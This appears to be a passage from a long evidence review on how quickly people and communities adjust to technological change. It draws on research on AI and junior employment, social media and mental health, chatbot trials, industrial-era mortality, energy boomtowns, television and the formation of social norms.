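Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, employment had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after they allowed for shocks to particular firms. A revision later that year put the fall at 16 percent. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.

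For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time.

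The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study mostly measures what happened to people who had jobs, and *Canaries* also finds little change for experienced workers. If employers respond to AI first by leaving junior posts unfilled, the earnings of existing staff can look normal while graduates struggle to find work. The surveys in which firms reported few job cuts may also miss this, because a manager who doesn't replace a departing junior may not count that as a cut.

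AI may not be the only reason fewer young Americans found these jobs. Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Young people usually suffer first when hiring slows for any reason. *Canaries* addresses some of these objections by comparing workers within the same firms. A sharper test would be whether junior hiring in exposed occupations recovers when overall hiring does.

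### If entry-level jobs go first

Leicht's *AI & Jobs* describes one side of the debate as treating AI as "normal automation", whose effects on jobs are temporary and beneficial on balance. The automation of telephone exchanges supports that view for the next generation of young women, who lost a common first job but found others, though not for the operators themselves. But operators' jobs were about 2 percent of young women's employment, and offices and restaurants were expanding. If AI closes the junior posts in software, law, accounting and customer service at once, far more young people will have to find other work.

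Using a chatbot takes little training, so workers who keep their jobs may adapt faster than they did to computers. People who don't get those jobs may have to learn very different skills, because much of the work that AI does least well, such as nursing or wiring a house, has little in common with office work. By the distance measure above, a would-be accountant who becomes an electrician makes a long move. Young people can make long moves more easily than older workers, provided they can find training places and employers willing to hire them.

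First jobs also train people for later ones. Suppose a profession has 10,000 members with forty-year careers and takes in 250 people a year, who each need ten years to become senior. If employers halve the intake for eight years because AI does the junior work, the profession loses 1,000 future seniors, and nobody notices the loss until the tenth year. If AI can do senior work by then, there will be no shortage, but the existing seniors will have to change jobs in mid-career. If it can't, employers will be short of seniors, and training replacements will take another ten years.

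When societies adjust through new generations of workers, young people also have to choose the right skills. The model of Adão and colleagues assumes that entrants know future wages. In the 1980s, students who saw that computer work paid well and trained for it guessed well. Software development looked like an equally good guess in 2021, but students who started a four-year degree in it that autumn graduated in 2025, into the age group and occupation for which *Canaries* found some of the largest falls in employment.

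## Natural experiments and trials on mental health

Since Toffler wrote that rapid change makes people ill, researchers have tested narrower claims. Some examined whether using a new technology made people anxious or depressed. Others counted deaths in places where people had lost jobs to machines or imports.

A simple survey cannot answer the first group's question, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, rather than the reverse. Better evidence comes from natural experiments and from trials that pay people to stop using the technology.

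### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it spread from college to college, so some students had it several semesters before others. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health.

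Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that 25 percent of students at one college report depression before Facebook arrives and 29 percent do afterwards, while at a college still without it the share rises from 24 to 26 percent. The increase is 4 points at the first college and 2 at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 2 points. This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. The economists therefore also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

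Facebook's arrival raised students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 53rd percentile. This was about 22 percent as large as the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent.

The most likely explanation is that students compared themselves with the lives they saw on Facebook. The effect was strongest among students with more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. There was little evidence that it harmed them by taking up their time.

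*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook then had profiles and friends but no feed of content, so the result may not hold for Instagram or TikTok.

### Paying people to log off

Trials can test later versions of the platforms. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest so far, run before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups knew the study was about logging off, which made people less likely to report feeling better to please the researchers.

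People who left Facebook for the longer period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. By comparison, the average psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27. An earlier and much smaller trial by two of the same economists found a gain of 0.09 after four weeks off Facebook.

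People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The trial therefore compares these platforms with other apps. It doesn't show what would happen if people spent the time with friends instead.

### Broadband and age

Studies of broadband can use hospital records instead of self-reports. In Italy, telephone companies could offer early broadband only in towns with a fibre link to a major exchange. Engineers had placed those exchanges long before for voice calls, so towns near them got broadband sooner for reasons unrelated to residents' health. *Lost in the net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025) found that access raised the prevalence of mental disorders by 0.08 standard deviations among people born between 1985 and 1995, with the harm coming from exposure before the age of 20, and did not change it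 among people born between 1974 and 1984.

Urgent and compulsory hospital admissions also rose, so people learning to recognise symptoms does not fully explain the increase. Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022) noted in a draft of the study that few Italians used social media in the period they covered. Something else on the internet must have caused some of the harm.

Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022), in *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health*, studied the spread of fibre-optic lines in Spain from 2007 to 2019, when Instagram and streaming became popular. A one-standard-deviation rise in a province's fibre use increased mental health diagnoses among 15- to 19-year-olds by 13.3 percent. Girls accounted for the whole increase, and the economists found no clear effect on people aged 20 to 24. Girls with faster internet were more likely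 to use it compulsively, slept less and got on worse with their parents, but online bullying did not rise. The estimated increase in self-harm and suicide attempts among girls aged 15 to 19 was 112 percent, which is so much larger than the other effects that it needs confirming elsewhere.

Broadband may harm adults' mental health too. In *The Effect of Broadband Internet on Mental Health-Related Disability Insurance Claims*, Fernández Guerrico and Tojerow found that broadband raised the rate of disability insurance claims for mental illness among Belgian adults by 0.054 percentage points, which is a small number of people but a 31 percent increase.

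### How much of the decline does this explain?

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media transformed childhood in the early 2010s and caused an international rise in teenage mental illness. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that researchers had looked for effects that large and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She added that young people who are already struggling may use the platforms more. A committee of the US National Academies had similarly concluded in its 2023 report *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the whole population, though the committee accepted that some young people come to harm.

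Much of the research in this dispute is correlational. Allcott and Gentzkow's team applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, and the estimates differed from the trial's result in unpredictable directions. This weakens the evidence from both Haidt's graphs of parallel trends and the many small associations cited by the other side.

The causal studies suggest a fairly small average harm, mostly between 0.04 and 0.09 standard deviations. One index of young Americans' emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about six times the effect in the 2020 Facebook trial. This comparison is rough because the indexes differ and the trial included only adults. Under assumptions they call relatively strong, Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over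 two decades.

Haidt reasonably replies that the harm may be collective. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay loses touch with them, so paying scattered individuals to quit cannot show what would happen if the whole class quit. In the college study, whole campuses joined Facebook at once, and the effect was about the same size as in the trials. This is mild evidence against a much larger collective effect, though Facebook in 2005 was a simpler product and its users were older than Haidt's teenagers.

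A small average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 95 people out of 100 feel no different and the other five get worse by 1.2 standard deviations, the average falls by 0.06. The college study found the largest effects, including more depression diagnoses and antidepressant use, among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits put them most at risk of mental illness. In the 2020 trial, leaving Instagram seemed to help women under 25 most, and leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most. These two results are tentative because the researchers had not planned the comparisons in advance.

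### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by eSafety, the regulator that enforces the rule, compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule took effect and about three months later. The share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

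Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change. The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from about 41 to 52 percent, while use of AI chatbots stayed about the same. A third of the parents whose children had recently used social media did not know it, up from 23 percent.

Other surveys found that more children were still online, partly because they asked about use as well as accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85 percent of under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through a friend's or relative's account. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds obeyed the ban after four months and about 5 percent did two months later. Teenagers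 said they would want two-thirds of their peers to comply before they did. If Haidt is right that the harm is collective, a ban that most children ignore will not relieve it.

Haidt and his colleagues Ravi Iyer and Zachary Rausch see early progress. They point out that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* These figures and the surveys can both be right, since a child can open a new account in minutes.

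The unchanged mental health scores therefore provide very little evidence about whether social media harms children, because most of those who used it before the ban still did. eSafety also had no comparison group of children outside the ban. It will survey families again up to late 2027, and platforms may have better age checks by then. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that the age at which children start may matter as much as the ban itself. That would fit the Italian finding about early exposure.

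### Do the effects fade?

School phone bans offer unusually direct evidence on how long people take to adjust. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared American schools that made pupils lock their phones in magnetic pouches for the day with similar schools that did not. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent.

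In the first year, pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and suspensions rose by about 16 percent. By the second year after adoption, well-being was 0.16 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been, and the extra suspensions had faded. Average test scores hardly changed in any year. Researchers who stopped after one year would have concluded that the pouches made pupils unhappy. The later figures come only from schools that adopted the pouches early, so part of the recovery may reflect differences between schools.

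Among the students who got Facebook in 2004 to 2006, by contrast, the harm grew with the length of exposure, for up to two and a half years. Braghieri and colleagues note that users might learn to protect themselves over a longer period, but their data cannot show this. In the Italian results, people who got broadband young were still having more disorders in their twenties. So there is evidence that a school can get used to a new rule within about a year, but little evidence that people get used to social media.

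### Deaths where jobs disappeared

The evidence on people who lose their livelihood comes from death records. In *Death by Robots?*, Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani (2022) compared American areas by how many industrial robots their industries adopted between 1993 and 2007. Because a local firm might buy robots when its workforce was already in trouble, they predicted each area's robot adoption from adoption by the same industries in Europe.

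Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. About 540 of every 100,000 American men in that age group died in 2000, so the increase was roughly 1.5 percent. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease contributed, in proportions that varied by age and sex.

Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied what happened after Congress ended the yearly risk that tariffs on Chinese goods would jump, in 2000. Deaths from overdose and suicide then rose faster in counties that made more of the affected goods, mainly among white people of working age. Displaced workers tended to stay in many of these counties.

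Lost jobs explain only part of the American rise in such deaths. The economist Christopher Ruhm estimated in *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?* (2018) that worsening economic conditions explain less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths, and he mainly blamed the supply of dangerous drugs. The two findings are compatible, since a factory closure may cause little extra mortality in a town with few opioids and good unemployment pay. O'Brien and his colleagues found weaker effects in states with more generous safety nets.

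This finding matters for the speed of adjustment because displaced workers who die before finding new jobs never adjust, however quickly the rest do. Unemployment pay can prevent some of those deaths if it already exists when a factory closes, whereas a retraining scheme that starts ten years later would be too late.

### Why the evidence comes late

The psychologist Amy Orben described a recurring pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 the American researcher Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Television later prompted the same worry, then video games, then social media. Each time, Orben argues, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch, with no general theory of how media affect people. By the time they report, the technology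 has usually spread and a newer one has taken the public's attention.

The dates support Orben's point about timing. Facebook opened in February 2004, and the study of its arrival at colleges came out in the *American Economic Review* 18 years and 9 months later, in November 2022.

| Technology | Available from | Causal study | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband in Italy | 1999 | 2022 (first draft) | About 23 years |
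| Facebook | February 2004 | November 2022 | 18.8 years |
| Instagram | October 2010 | April 2025 | 14.5 years |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | March 2025 | 2.3 years |

The delay for Facebook is shorter if one counts drafts from 2021 or the small trials that began to appear in 2016. But students answered the survey questions while Facebook was spreading, and for more than ten years nobody matched their answers to the dates each college got Facebook. Much of the delay therefore had nothing to do with waiting for the harm to appear.

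AI has made natural experiments harder, despite the apparent progress in the ChatGPT row, because ChatGPT arrived almost everywhere at once. Researchers who want a comparison group now usually have to recruit one.

### Trials of chatbots

The 2025 study in the table, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, is a trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversation. The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce dependence.

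People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. The surveys of teenagers have the same weakness. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

In a 2025 trial with 183 people, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had half the participants talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day for three weeks, while the other half played word games. They found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. Chatbots built for treatment have done better. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, which clinicians at Dartmouth trained, adults with depression reported that their symptoms fell by 51 percent on average over four weeks, much more than among people on a waiting list.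 People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is.

None of these trials could detect rare harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people among 800 million users, but a trial of 981 people would include one or two. The estimate does not show whether the chatbot helped or harmed these users. The trials also enrolled adults, while most of the public alarm has been about teenagers.

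### Companion chatbots in court

Lawsuits have driven much of the response to AI chatbots. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a strong attachment to one of its characters. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, and other families sued too. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

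California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law came 40 months after Character.AI opened, whereas Australia's rule on social media came almost 22 years after Facebook opened. American juries found Meta liable for harming young users only in 2026, with penalties of almost $1 billion so far that year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* (2026).

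Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and that under-18s' accounts and data will not pass to the new owner. Courts and legislators acted in response to a handful of deaths, years before any trial could have measured the risk. It is still unknown whether talking to its characters leaves the remaining users better or worse off.

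## Long-run studies of communities under rapid change

The chatbot trials lasted three or four weeks and measured individuals. A town can take decades to adjust, and some of what it may lose, such as trust between neighbours, is hard to see in any one person. Researchers have followed only a few whole communities for long enough. The longest records come from British cities in the nineteenth century.

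### Deaths in the industrial cities

In *Health and Wealth*, the historian Simon Szreter calls economic growth profoundly disruptive, particularly for people's health. Elsewhere he describes "four Ds", in which growth causes disruption, then deprivation, disease and death. Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in British towns of more than 100,000 people fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 or 30 in the 1830s and 1840s.

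The speed of growth alone cannot explain that fall, since towns also grew very fast between 1780 and 1820 without a rise in death rates. Szreter mainly blames politics. After 1820, he argues, small employers and workers no longer shared political interests, local taxpayers resisted spending on water and drains, and the fastest-growing towns already had little local government.

Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, doubts that there was a special urban mortality crisis in the 1830s and 1840s. The mortality estimate for the 1830s depends on Glasgow's burial records alone. For the 1840s, Szreter and Mooney used official tables that covered a single year for Liverpool and only the most urban districts for Manchester. Davenport recalculated the figures using seven years of deaths in the same districts that the later statistics cover.

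| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 39 |

On these figures, there was no slump in the 1840s, but also no progress for thirty years. Death rates among small children also rose in places with little industry. In Morchard Bishop, an isolated Devon parish, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth in 1825–37, and the rate in the surrounding district in 1838–44 was 86. Small children's death rates also rose in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. Davenport attributes much of the rise to scarlet fever, which seems to have become more deadly in the 1830s. Szreter and Mooney contested this, and Davenport answered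 them in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*.

Both sides use the same figures from 1850 onwards, which show little gain until the 1870s. The reformer Edwin Chadwick published his report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population in 1842. The Public Health Act of 1848 left most towns to decide for themselves, and Parliament did not require every district to have a sanitary authority until the 1870s. This lag of about thirty years is similar to those in factory law, and the average person born in Manchester around 1840 died before the city's life expectancy clearly improved.

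Historians still disagree about how much of the improvement came from sewers and clean water. Scarlet fever caused 14.8 percent of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales in the 1860s and 3.6 percent in the 1880s, and sewers had little to do with that decline. People in British towns did not live as long as country people until the 1930s, so full recovery took much longer than the first improvement.

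### What happened in the energy boomtowns

Victorian registrars counted deaths, but no one surveyed the people of Manchester about whether they trusted their neighbours. American sociologists began asking such questions in the 1970s, when high energy prices brought mines, gas fields and power plants to small towns in the West.

In 1974 the psychologist Eldean Kohrs described life in Gillette, Wyoming, where coal workers lived in crowded trailers and children went to school in shifts. He reported more divorce, drinking and depression, and one suicide attempt for every 250 people. Newspapers took up his phrase "Gillette Syndrome". Two years later, according to Jacquet's *Energy Boomtowns & Natural Gas* (2009), John Gilmore wrote in *Science* that a town could usually manage growth of 5 percent a year, but that growth above 15 percent would break down its housing and labour markets and its system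 for financing public facilities. A town doubles in about fourteen years at 5 percent and in about five at 15 percent.

Gilmore thought the damage reinforced itself. When housing and schools fall short, workers leave or change jobs, productivity drops, and investors become reluctant to pay for the missing housing and schools. Rapid growth may also weaken trust by lowering what sociologists call the "density of acquaintanceship", the share of a community that a typical resident knows personally. Suppose each person in a town of 1,000 knows 600 others. If the town doubles and each person now knows 700, the density falls from 60 to 35 percent, even though everyone knows more people. Adults may then be less likely to recognise a teenager who is in trouble, or to help a stranger.

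The early evidence for all this was poor. Kohrs and others relied mostly on interviews and impressions, usually without a comparison town. Kenneth Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 1982 that the case for social disruption rested on "undocumented assertions, questionable interpretations of evidence and superficial analyses" (quoted in the Montana Board of Crime Control's *Social Impacts of Oil and Gas Development on Eastern Montana Communities*, 2013). They also pointed out, much as critics of Ogburn did, that the West had a short and quarrelsome history, so there might never have been a settled rural harmony to disrupt.

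Sociologists responded with studies that used random samples and comparison towns, and the results supported some of the claims. *Rapid growth and fear of crime* (Krannich, Greider and Little, 1985) surveyed 441 adults in four small towns in Utah and Wyoming. People in the boomtowns had experienced no more crime than people elsewhere, but they were more afraid of it. Most earlier research had found little fear of crime in the countryside, according to *Fear of Crime in Rapidly Changing Rural Communities* (Krannich, Berry and Greider, 1989). Newcomers may have been the most afraid. *Rural migration, rapid growth, and fear of crime* (2002) found that people who had moved to Evanston, Wyoming, and Delta, Utah, during the boom were more fearful.

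Crime itself can also rise. Wyoming Public Media's *Bakken Oil Region Boom Sent Crime Rates Soaring* (2019) describes a study sponsored by the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics that linked the oil boom in Montana and North Dakota to a significant increase in violence. That boom brought in many young men on short contracts, which may be why it did more harm than some earlier booms.

### How long Delta took to recover

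Delta's recovery is the best documented, because sociologists surveyed its residents before, during and after its boom. Deseret News (2026) reports that 23 Utah towns, Los Angeles and five neighbouring cities jointly built a coal plant there, with both units finished by 1987. Residents reported the most harm at the start, before the fastest growth. Gilmore had described a similar sequence of attitudes, from enthusiasm to uncertainty, then near panic, then adaptation.

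When Ralph Brown, Shawn Dorius and Richard Krannich went back to Delta in the early 2000s, residents rated their quality of life and their satisfaction with the town almost as highly as before the boom. Jacquet and Kay (2014), in *The Unconventional Boomtown*, summarise the study as evidence of a cycle of boom, bust and recovery, with recovery coming within about fifteen years of the end of construction. Recovery probably took less time than that, because Michael Smith, Krannich and Lori Hunter (2001) followed Delta and three other western towns up to 1995 and found that the disruption had largely faded by then, about eight years after the plant was finished.

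Delta had unusual help. The developer spent about $100 million on a town of a few thousand people. The money began to arrive before most of the newcomers, and local officials had wide discretion over how to use it. Eight to fifteen years is therefore how long a well-funded town needed to recover. Krannich, quoted in Legally Sociable's *Modern-day boom towns in the American West*, says recovery came once the workforce stabilised and "infrastructure caught up with demand". This suggests that building schools and water mains late would delay a town's recovery.

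However, the surveys sampled whoever lived in the town at the time, so they missed anyone who had disliked the boom enough to leave. A town's average can recover even if some of its original residents never do, just as jobs returned to the places hit by Chinese imports but not to the same workers.

Satisfaction is also only one part of recovery. The Rural Blog (2014) describes a study of 391 rural counties in nine states that had oil and gas booms between 1975 and 1985. After the bust, unemployment persisted and income per person fell below what economists would have expected without a boom. LSE (2016) reports that payments to the unemployed rose just after the boom peaked and never returned to their earlier level. Many of these counties had no equivalent of Delta's power plant, which kept operating and provided permanent jobs.

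### Television and the use of evenings

When a construction boom ends and the crews leave, people can go back to their old habits if they still want to. But television stayed, and it took up hours that people had once spent in other ways. In such a case there may be no recovery to measure, only a new pattern of life and whatever people build to replace what they lost.

In 1973, television first reached a Canadian town whose valley had blocked the signal. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues surveyed the town just before and again two years later, along with two similar towns that already had television. Before television arrived, the town's residents took part in more community activities than people in the other towns. Two years later they took part in fewer than before, most clearly in sports. The study was careful but covered only three towns.

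The economist Benjamin Olken (2009) studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Mountains weaken broadcast signals in some villages but not in others equally far from a transmitter, so he could compare villages whose reception differed for reasons unrelated to their social life. Where reception was better, people spent more time with television and radio, joined in fewer social activities and reported less trust in others. But villagers discussed just as much at public meetings, and officials stole no more from road projects. Olken measured the theft by having engineers estimate what each road should have cost.

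Matthew Gentzkow (2006) studied how television affected voting in the United States, using the fact that the Second World War and then a freeze on new licences had delayed its arrival in some cities. He found that television lowered voter turnout by enough to explain between a quarter and a half of the decline since the 1950s. People also read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. The effect on turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered and television mostly ignored.

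In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans had been joining fewer clubs, attending fewer meetings and seeing less of their friends since the 1960s. He guessed that electronic entertainment, mainly television, caused about a quarter of the decline. He attributed about half to less active generations replacing a civic-minded one, though some of these younger people had grown up with television. Critics replied that people had moved to other kinds of association, such as support groups and youth soccer, and that heavy television viewers may differ from others to begin with.

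The natural experiments answer the second objection and support Putnam on participation. They give less support to his view of the consequences of lower participation, since Olken's villages governed themselves as well as before. Gentzkow's result suggests that when a change is permanent, we should look at whether anything replaced what the old habit provided. Local newspapers gave people information about the candidates they were voting for, which television did not provide for many years.

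### When local people resist

English farm labourers responded more directly to new technology in 1830. They had spent much of the winter beating grain from the straw by hand, and threshing machines took that work away. Crowds smashed machines and burned ricks across the south and east in what became known as the Captain Swing riots, after the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

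Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify which parishes had threshing machines. Farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, so the two economists also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best, and had no other obvious link to unrest. Parishes with machines had more riots. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work, and stronger where enclosure had already made them poorer. Despite their high death rates, the industrial cities therefore seem to have reduced unrest in the nearby countryside by offering other work.

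The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, farmers in much of the south were slow to bring the machines back. The rioters may have given the next generation some time to adapt.

Americans who oppose AI data centres can vote against them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026, most of which would restrict construction in some way. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents mentioned utility bills, water and air pollution. These votes are a poor guide to national opinion, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

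Some of the effects voters fear would be temporary. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Jacquet estimated that Sublette County, Wyoming, had about the same number of temporary workers at the height of its gas drilling. They added 21 percent to the population, and official figures mostly left them out. That many workers would make little difference to a large city but would cause a small boom in a rural county. Developers often build in phases, so the county might have several booms, and Jacquet and Kay warn that the old studies of one boom and one bust are a weak guide to repeated ones.

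A finished data centre employs about 50 people, many fewer than a coal plant. The tax revenue lasts, and in one Virginia locality it made up 31 percent of local revenue. The demand for electricity also lasts, and the commission estimated that it could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, on top of inflation. The commission found less reason to worry about water, since most of the state's data centres used no more than a large office building.

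A local vote is an effective way to stop the construction crews, the noise and the loss of land. It does much less to limit electricity bills, because a utility spreads its costs over customers in many counties, including those that voted no. Boomtown researchers described the same mismatch in the 1970s, when one county collected the taxes from a mine and the workers' children went to school in another. States and their utility regulators can change who pays for new power lines, but town councils mostly cannot.

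The opposition might soften as towns get used to the buildings, as it did in Delta. But a survey in the northern Great Plains found that people who had lived near energy projects expected less economic benefit and more social harm from them than people who had not. Delta may eventually offer a better test, because in 2025 Joule Capital Partners announced plans for a large data-centre campus in Millard County, where Delta is. Sociologists already have more than twenty years of residents' answers to compare with future ones.

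## Experiments and field studies on how fast norms form

Social norms settle questions that nobody votes on, such as whether it is rude to answer a phone at dinner. A social norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that people enforce on one another. Drinking coffee at eight every morning is only a habit, because nobody minds if you stop. A norm also differs from a law, because neighbours, colleagues and strangers enforce it rather than police and courts.

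In *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2024) separately measured three parts of the norm for how far apart people stand in a supermarket checkout queue. Between June 2021 and February 2022, 1,977 people in Rome used a slider to show how far apart they thought others stood, how far apart they thought others believed people should stand, and how close they thought someone could come before others objected. The government's rule of at least one metre stayed the same throughout, but officials had no practical way to enforce it.

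Over the summer, weekly deaths from COVID-19 in the region fell from 74 to 7, and the distance people expected others to keep fell from 103 to 95 centimetres. Deaths then rose to 123 a week by February, but the expected distance kept shrinking until mid-November and never got back to a metre. Throughout, respondents believed that others still thought a metre was right. But the distance at which they expected someone to object fell from 91 centimetres to about 80 over the summer, and rose only to 85 by January. The norm therefore weakened within two months and recovered late and only in part.

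### When a minority can change a convention

Historians can rarely say how many people it took to change a norm. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which they controlled how many people pushed for a change. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. Players earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They saw only their partner's choice, yet every group soon agreed on a name.

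The researchers then added people who were instructed to always use the same alternative name. When these people made up less than 25 percent of a group, on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 percent or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the others switched. The largest minority that failed to change the group's choice was 21 percent. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single person, and only the larger one succeeded.

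The threshold is sharp because each player who switches to the new name then uses it with others, which makes them more likely to switch too. Suppose a player remembers the last 12 partners and switches once seven of them have used the new name. If 15 percent of the group pushes the new name, a player meets at least seven such partners out of 12 by chance about once in 1,500 times. At 25 percent, it happens about once in 70 times.

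Centola and colleagues warn that the threshold is not always a quarter. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent. A name in a game is also unusually easy to give up, because players did not grow up with it and nobody thinks less of them for dropping it. Centola and colleagues calculated that some attachment to the old name would raise the threshold only slightly, but did not test this with people.

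In another experiment, reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gradually changed players' preferences so that the old norm suited them less and less. Many groups kept it anyway, even when the players themselves set the penalty for breaking it. In their VoxEU column, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, they note that this makes it hard to know whether a norm reflects what people currently think. Ogburn had trouble dating the start of a lag for much the same reason, since people can follow a custom for years after most have privately stopped believing in it.

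### Hand washing in 43 countries

Handwashing norms changed quickly early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys in 43 countries, conducted in 2019 and again between March and July 2020, with 30,431 respondents in all. Respondents chose which of six situations, such as coming home or shaking hands, called for handwashing. The average number chosen rose from 4.07 to 4.50, and it rose in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data.

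Other norms hardly changed. People did not become stricter about stealing shared supplies or listening to music at a funeral, and they reported punishing rule-breakers slightly less often. The researchers had expected norms to become stricter in general, because countries with a history of war and disease tend to have stricter norms. If threats do make norms stricter, the effect takes longer than a few months to appear.

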